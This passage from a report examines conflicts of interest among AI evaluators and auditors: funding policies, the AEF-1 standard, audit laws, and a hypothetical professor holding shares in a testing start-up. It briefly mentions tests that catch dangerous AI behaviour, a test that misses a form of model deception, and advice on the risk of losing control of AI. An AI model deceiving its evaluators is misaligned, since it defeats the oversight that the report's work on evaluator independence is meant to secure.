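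They also propose public money for independent work and a standing international panel, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to assess research on information technology. They would like journalists to ask scientists routinely whether a technology company has funded them, which would cost nothing and require no legislation.

### Rules that assessors set for themselves

Organisations that test models before release mostly write their own rules. The nearest thing to a common standard is AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of such organisations. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, helped to write it and has explained how it applies each part:

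- **Access.** SecureBio asks for a version of the model close to the one the public will get, and for another without safety filters. If it thinks it had too little access to judge a risk, its public report says so.
- **Conflicts.** It asks some companies to cover the cost of a test and takes nothing from others, and it discloses which. No payment may depend on the results.
- **Autonomy.** It chooses the methods and controls the analysis and the text.
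- **Redactions.** A developer sees the report early and can point out confidential business information, but cannot remove a finding because it is unfavourable. SecureBio states whether any redaction affects its conclusions.

SecureBio also protects its tests in ways the standard does not require. It keeps a holdout set, as Epoch does for FrontierMath, and gives developers only summary results so they cannot train a model to pass the tests. It normally publishes its own report alongside the company's to stop the company from quoting it out of context.

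AEF-1 is flexible because its rules on access and redactions mostly require assessors to tell readers about the conditions of a test. Transluce can report on its OpenAI pilot under the standard even though its contract stops it from publishing results on internal models. A stricter standard would force assessors to turn down such contracts, and OpenAI might then have had no outside assessor for those tests. Because of this flexibility, following AEF-1 does not make an assessment independent, though it does make it easier to see how independent the assessment was.

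Assessors disagree most about money. METR takes none from AI companies and also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers, so a company's staff can't give money on its behalf. METR promises to disclose any conflict it cannot remove. A small part of its income comes from the European Union's AI Office, which it advises on measuring the risk of losing control of AI.

Refusing fees is expensive. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR has to compete on pay with AI companies for the people it needs. An assessor that could not afford good researchers would not be very useful, even if it were independent.

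Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly paid for their work, as they are in larger and older industries. Most safety testing outside AI works this way, and it keeps the field from depending on donations from a few rich people with their own opinions about AI. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research institute, accepts money from AI developers but limits it. Its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*, caps revenue from developers, including charities acting for them, at 10% of its annual total. With a budget of $10 million, for example, it could earn up to $1 million from them and survive losing all of it. FAR.AI also says it has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish. It may hold back a finding to prevent harm, such as a weakness that a developer has not fixed yet, but not to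 spare a company embarrassment in front of competitors.

A cap on paid work has a practical advantage over a ban because it lets an institute take jobs it can learn from without coming to depend on more of them. But the cap doesn't cover free model access, which may now be worth more to an assessor than a fee.

Few of these policies cover friendship, which matters because many people in the field have worked, studied or lived together. Coefficient Giving, the large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, asks staff who recommend grants to list relatives, partners, close friends, mentors and past employers who overlap with the grants, and to update the list at least once a year. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* bars the AI news outlet's reporters from covering an AI company that employs their spouse, and bars staff from owning individual shares in companies they write about,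 but the outlet does not disclose friendships. A public list of friends would be embarrassing and soon out of date, so a private list with a manager who acts on it is probably the better model for assessors too.

### Auditors and the laws that would require them

An auditor goes further than an assessor by checking a company's conduct against a standard and giving a verdict that other people rely on. METR was careful about this distinction early on. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR should not get credit for having "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because it worked under non-disclosure agreements and lacked both the necessary access and the right to report what it found.

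Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, from 1 January 2028 the law requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance with it and publish summaries. Unlike OpenAI's assessors, these auditors will have clients that are legally required to hire someone. But each developer still chooses its own auditor, and firms competing for the work know that it will be tempted to pick the one with the most lenient reputation.

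*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes several safeguards against conflicts of interest besides disclosure and cooling-off periods. All auditors would work on standard terms, so a company could not pick an auditor for its lenient contract. Auditors would choose their own measures of safety instead of checking the ones the company prefers. A new nonprofit would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which has inspected the auditors of American listed companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

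In a field this small, cooling-off periods rule out some of the people best equipped to audit a company. Miles Brundage, the proposal's lead author, led policy research at OpenAI until October 2024 and now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing. A two-year rule would have kept him from auditing OpenAI until October 2026, even though he would know where to look for problems. The rule is still worth having for whoever signs the audit, since a former employee can explain how the company works without deciding whether it passes.

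The proposal also calls for other ways of paying auditors. Brundage has since suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research. A regulator might draw a name from a list of accredited auditors and fix the fee in advance. The company could object to an auditor for a good reason, such as the auditor's shares in a competitor, but could not choose the replacement. This would go further than disclosure, because the auditor could not win the next contract by being lenient.

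Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund to pay assessors, with the first money coming from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association. Pooling would stop one company from punishing an assessor by cutting off its fees, but the companies as a group could still prefer lenient assessors. Someone other than the companies would therefore need to decide who gets the money.

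Two California bills introduced in 2025 rely on public officials to police the independence of AI certifiers and auditors. Under SB 813 as introduced, the state's attorney general would license private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits. The attorney general would consider a body's independence from the AI industry before licensing it, and could withdraw the licence if a later change compromised that independence. But certification would be voluntary and developers could choose among the licensed bodies, which would then compete for customers. Under the more modest AB 1405, AI auditors would enrol with a state agency, which would publish their names and take reports of misconduct. Enrolment would not make auditors independent, but the state would need a register before it could strike off bad ones.

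The European Union has the same problem under its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which relies on qualified independent evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop planned for July on the independence and qualifications these evaluators should have. Anyone who answered had a chance to influence the rules for their own work, so RAND's form of disclosure would have been appropriate.

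Technology can remove some conflicts of interest without any rule about people. MINT Research describes a test in the summer of 2026 in which AVERI ran a small Google model on secret questions inside a secure computer. Google could not see the questions, and AVERI could not see the model's inner workings. OpenAI had to promise not to train on FrontierMath, but this test required no such promise. The arrangement had considerable limits, since AVERI relied on Google's own cloud services to verify the computer, some of its code stayed hidden, and only Google received the score. AVERI took no payment for the test and accepts no cash from frontier companies or their executives, though it takes model credits from six AI companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

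### A professor with 2% of a start-up

In a hypothetical case, a professor owns 2% of a start-up that tests AI models for weaknesses. Investors value the company at $50 million, so her stake is worth $1 million. The start-up then wins a contract with a frontier developer, and its value rises by 10% to $55 million. Her stake is now worth $1.1 million, a gain of $100,000 on paper.

Her interest exists before anyone signs the contract. If a favourable paper from her lab would raise the chance of winning it by five percentage points, the paper is worth 5% of $100,000 to her, or $5,000 on average. She would have to report this stake under the Public Health Service rule if a health agency funded the study, but if the developer or a foundation funded it, she might have to tell only her university and the journal.

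#### Her papers

Disclosure is most useful when a researcher has a financial stake in a company that could gain from her paper, provided that the disclosure is specific. A statement such as "The author advises a technology company" is nearly useless, even if true. She should write that she owns 2% of a company that sells the kind of test the paper recommends, and that the company would gain if developers followed the recommendation. Readers can then examine the comparison with rival tests more closely. If the paper evaluates the company's own product, she should also let a colleague with no stake choose the rival tests and do the analysis, which is a form of recusal.

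Selling the shares would remove the financial interest from her next paper, but not from one she designed while she owned them. *Nature* requires disclosure of interests from the past three years, so she would have to keep disclosing the stake for some time after selling it. This is sensible because people who sell shares rarely give up the views that went with them right away.

#### Her peer reviews

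Suppose an editor asks a researcher at an AI company to review a paper which finds that a competitor's test catches more dangerous behaviour than her company's. Readers will never learn that she reviewed the paper, so they cannot take her conflict of interest into account. She can disclose it only to the editor, who may not know enough about the market to judge how serious it is.

A reviewer who owns shares in an AI company should decline to review a competitor's paper. Declining does her no harm and causes the journal little trouble, as long as a few other people can judge the paper. A conference's matching system may not flag the conflict, because the competitor's scientists are neither her colleagues nor her co-authors. If she sells her shares, she can review such papers again, though she might still prefer her own method, as most researchers do.

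#### Her students

A doctoral student finds that the start-up's test misses a common form of deception. Her supervisor could lose the contract if the result is published. The student knows this because her supervisor disclosed her stake in the first week, but the disclosure gave the student no way to protect herself. She cannot discount her supervisor's advice the way a reader discounts a paper, because her supervisor will decide when she graduates and write her references.

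Partial recusal works better. A second supervisor with no stake approves the student's topic, decides whether a result is ready to publish, and takes over any dispute about it. The student does no work for the start-up while the professor has power over her degree. Someone has to set up this arrangement. Under a policy from MIT (2017), the official who handled a complex case could be the head of the researcher's own department, lab or centre. A head of department is usually a good choice because she understands the work, but would be a poor one if she sat on the developer's board.

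Divestment would be the simplest solution for students, who would then have no contract to worry about. But it may be too much to demand of every professor with a company, because universities want professors to start companies and students often learn a lot at these companies.

#### Her seat on a safety committee

The developer asks her to join the committee that decides whether its models are safe to release. She declares her stake and promises to leave the room when the committee chooses a testing company. These steps deal with the conflict of interest created by the $100,000.

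It does not cover the rest because, as with Kolter and Gray Swan, the committee's safety requirements could raise demand for testing across the industry. If the start-up wins five such contracts instead of one, and each adds 10% to its value, it will be worth about $80.5 million and she will gain about $610,000. Her recusal covers about a sixth of that gain. To cover the rest, she would have to stay out of every discussion of how much testing a model needs, which would leave little point in having her on the committee. Paul Christiano accepted a similar reduction in his role at CAISI when he gave up all model evaluations, but he was already an adviser there, while she has not yet taken her seat.

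Disclosure is a poor substitute for recusal. Her colleagues on the committee would have to estimate how much of her enthusiasm for testing came from her shares, and then tell her so directly. The jar experiment suggests that they would correct too little for her bias, and the later work suggests that politeness would make them correct even less.

So she should sell before she takes the seat. If she waits, she may learn that a contract is coming and have to choose between keeping the gain and selling on information that the buyer doesn't have. Selling early may lose her money, because shares in a private company are hard to sell, the other owners may have a right to refuse a buyer, and an investor who knows she has to sell will offer less. At a 30% discount, she would receive $700,000 for a stake worth $1 million on paper. The developer should not make up the difference, since that would replace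 one financial tie with another. Instead of selling, she could give the shares to a charity she does not control, or keep them and turn down the seat.
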